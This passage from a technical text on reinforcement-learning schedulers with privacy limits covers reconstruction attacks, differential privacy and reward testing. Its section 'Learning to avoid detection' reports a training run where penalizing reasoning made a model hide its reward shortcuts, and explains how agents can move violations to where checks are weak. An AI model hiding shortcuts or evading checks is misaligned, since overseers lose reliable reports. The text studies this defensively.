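Each device in the table obeys its cap, but any two together exceed the tolerance. If one person can own several devices, the cap should apply to the owner. If the designer doesn't know who owns which devices, dividing the cap by the number of devices that might cooperate is safer but requires more devices. Protecting against any two cooperating devices would limit each device to one first-layer map of a car picture, so the 64 maps would need 64 of the simulated system's 70 devices.

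Repeated requests create a similar gap, because the count of maps sent to each device restarts with each picture. If a camera photographs the same parked car many times and the agent assigns the maps differently each time, a device limited to two maps per picture could collect all 64 after 32 pictures. Giving each device the same maps every time would prevent this, or the state could record what each device has already received from that scene. The attack experiments didn't cover repeated pictures, so it is unknown how much an attacker would gain in practice.

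The third gap is that the tests don't rule out stronger attacks. A low SSIM shows that one particular attack failed, and better ones seem to exist. In a deep layer of the network for faces, an attacker with all 512 maps scored 0.26, but one with only 256 scored 0.39. An ideal attacker could ignore the extra maps, so more maps should never lower the score. The attack with 512 maps evidently wasn't the best possible, and its score is a lower bound on what a device could recover.

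The scores are also averages over many pictures, so some pictures may leak much more than average. Baccour and colleagues leave other types of attack to future work, and the attack on several consecutive layers described earlier already raised the average score.

Wang and colleagues note that attackers can reconstruct inputs more easily with side information, and that servers may combine reconstruction with attempts to steal the model. They still use SSIM as their privacy cost, partly because they consider it independent of the attacker. That is doubtful, since the SSIM score depends on the method chosen to reconstruct the input.

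The agent's violation rate can't reveal any of these gaps, because the program counts every placement as permitted. The designer has to run attacks that weren't used to set the cap, including some with pooled maps and repeated pictures.

There is also no rule for combining SSIM scores from separate disclosures. Two devices that each score 0.04 can reach 0.69 together. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced **differential privacy**, which they designed to make such sums possible. It requires random noise in whatever the program releases. For a single private picture, a release satisfies it with parameter ε if no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one picture the camera might have taken as with any other.

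The parameters add up. If the program makes k releases about the same picture with parameters ε₁ to εₖ, the total loss is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person is in the picture. The table shows the highest probability the observer could reach after releases that each have ε = 0.1.

| Releases | Total ε | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
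| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

One release reveals very little, but 100 together could reveal almost everything. A tighter calculation bounds the total privacy loss from the 100 releases at about 5.9, which is still a weak guarantee, and the designer must accept a 1-in-100,000 chance that the bound fails.

The sum holds no matter which devices receive the releases, so it covers devices that pool their data. It also covers every attack, since no later computation on the outputs can increase the privacy loss. It covers repeated pictures as long as the program adds the losses from all pictures of the same private scene to one total. The limit on this total is a cumulative constraint, so the state can include the remaining allowance, and a mask can block any release that would exceed it.

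Baccour and colleagues avoided noise because it can make classification less accurate, and protecting a whole picture takes a lot of it. Their maps contain no noise, so they don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. A cap on maps may still be the practical choice, but it protects only against attacks similar to those the designer has tried.

### Learning to avoid detection

A penalty works only when the program detects the violation. If detection is imperfect, an agent can earn more reward either by breaking fewer limits or by breaking them where the program doesn't check.

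Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a measured case from language model training. In a small run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. (A shortcut here means a way of scoring well without properly doing the task.) A passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report gives these changes over the course of training:

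| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model didn't take fewer of them, so someone who monitored only the wording would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track how many the model took, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

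In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The result applies most directly to schedulers built on language models, especially if the designer penalizes them for writing about breaking limits. It doesn't carry over directly to an agent like RL-DistPrivacy's, which writes no reasoning to censor. A simulator also records exactly where each map went, so an agent can't hide a placement from it.

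The same incentive can exist without any intention to deceive. Suppose a violation gains a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 5 if the program detects it. The program detects 90% of violations on device B but only 20% on device C. A violation on B then earns 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 on average, while one on C earns 2 − 1 = 1. If an agent that made 50 violations on each device moves them all to C, detected violations fall from 55 to 20, although the total is still 100.

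This could happen wherever a measurement is used in place of the limit itself, such as a device's own report of its free memory, a keyword search for private details or a single reconstruction attack. The sign is that the check used in the reward and an independent check give different results. The designer should therefore keep at least one check out of training, and plant some violations to see how many each check catches. No penalty deters violations that are never detected. Otherwise, the penalty has to exceed the gain from a violation divided by the detection rate, which comes to 10 on device C.

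### Testing the reward and the agent

Most of these problems are easier to find before the main training run. The first test is to solve a few small cases exactly, each with two or three devices and a handful of tasks. The smallest can be solved by listing every plan, and larger ones by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state. If the best policy under the reward breaks a limit or rejects feasible tasks, the reward needs changing.

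Solving a system is often faster than training an agent on it. Golla and colleagues solved a system with four servers and 3.9 million states in 0.26 seconds, while training one agent on it took 73 seconds. With five equal servers and two classes of task, the solution took 3.4 seconds and 485 MB of memory. Each extra server multiplies the number of queue states by nine, so the method soon becomes impractical.

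An exact solution also helps show whether a poor result comes from the reward or from the learning. In the smallest system, well-tuned agents with separate penalties for each class had costs 9% to 11% above the optimum. In the larger systems their costs were 41% to 76% above it, and a simple tuned rule beat their average. Training ten times longer didn't close the gap. The policies that maximised these rewards were nearly optimal, so the problem was the learning, and changing the penalties again would have been the wrong response.

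A calculated policy is optimal only for the information in its state. In one of Middelhuis and colleagues' processes, serving cases in order of arrival did 2.7% better than the supposedly optimal policy. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it has a plausible explanation. The best strategy was to finish cases that already had one of their two activities complete, and the agent's state didn't identify those cases. If a simple rule beats the calculated optimum, the designer should check what the state leaves out.

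The next test lets an agent act at random and measures how often its actions are feasible, both per step and over whole episodes. Some episodes should start with the devices nearly full. In the two-task example, half of the first placements are feasible but only a quarter of the complete plans are. If thousands of random episodes earn no reward, the agent will probably need a mask, earlier rewards or a rule that zeroes fewer rewards.

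The designer should then score some fixed policies by hand, including one that does nothing and one that deliberately breaks a limit. For a hard limit, the feasible plan should come first, and doing nothing should beat the deliberate violation. These are the returns in the two-task example with an added option to decline a task:

| Policy | Violation earns 0, declining earns 0 | Violation −4, declining −2 | Violation −8, declining −2 |
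|---|---|---|---|
| Place both tasks feasibly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Decline private task 1, put task 2 on A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Decline both | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Expose task 1 on B, put task 2 on A | 3 | −1 | −5 |

The first reward fails because refusing the private task and exposing it both score higher than the feasible plan. The second makes the right policy optimal, but exposing the task still scores higher than doing nothing, which could matter before an agent has found the feasible plan. Only the third reward puts the options in the right order.

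If a trained agent misbehaves, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. A higher return for the original suggests a loophole in the reward. If the corrected episode earns more, the reward was probably right and the agent failed to learn from it.

After training, each violation rate needs its own figure, separate from the return and from the other rates. Refusals should have one too, because otherwise an agent can lower its violation rate by doing less. The designer should report all of these per step and per request. If errors are independent, the share of requests without a violation is the per-step share raised to the number of steps. For 90% of requests to comply over 17 layers, each layer has to comply with probability

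0.9^(1/17) = 0.994

or 99.4% of the time. The required rate depends heavily on what counts as a step:

| Unit | Steps per request | Compliance needed for 90% of requests | Requests that comply if each step does 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, LeNet | 9 | 98.8% | 91% |
| Layer, CIFAR network | 17 | 99.4% | 84% |
| Feature map, LeNet | 75 | 99.86% | 47% |

Real errors often cluster in the same difficult requests, which makes the request rate better than this calculation suggests. Even in the worst case, where no two errors fall in the same request, a rate of 99.4% per layer leaves just under 90% of 17-layer requests free of violations, so the target hardly depends on assuming independence. Inferring the layer rate from the request rate is less reliable, so the designer has to measure both.

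A report of zero leaks also needs to include the number of requests tested. If 300 independent test requests produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no leak.

The last test is to make the problem harder by tightening limits, removing devices and adding requests until some requests have no feasible placement. Refusals should rise, while violations of hard limits stay at zero. If privacy violations rise instead, the agent was avoiding them only because feasible placements were available.

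When half the devices left RL-DistPrivacy's system, Baccour and colleagues tracked only the total reward. Readers can't tell from that total whether the agent, while adapting, leaked pictures or only chose devices that had left. A test for a hard limit should also count violations during adaptation, because a picture leaked before the agent recovers stays exposed.
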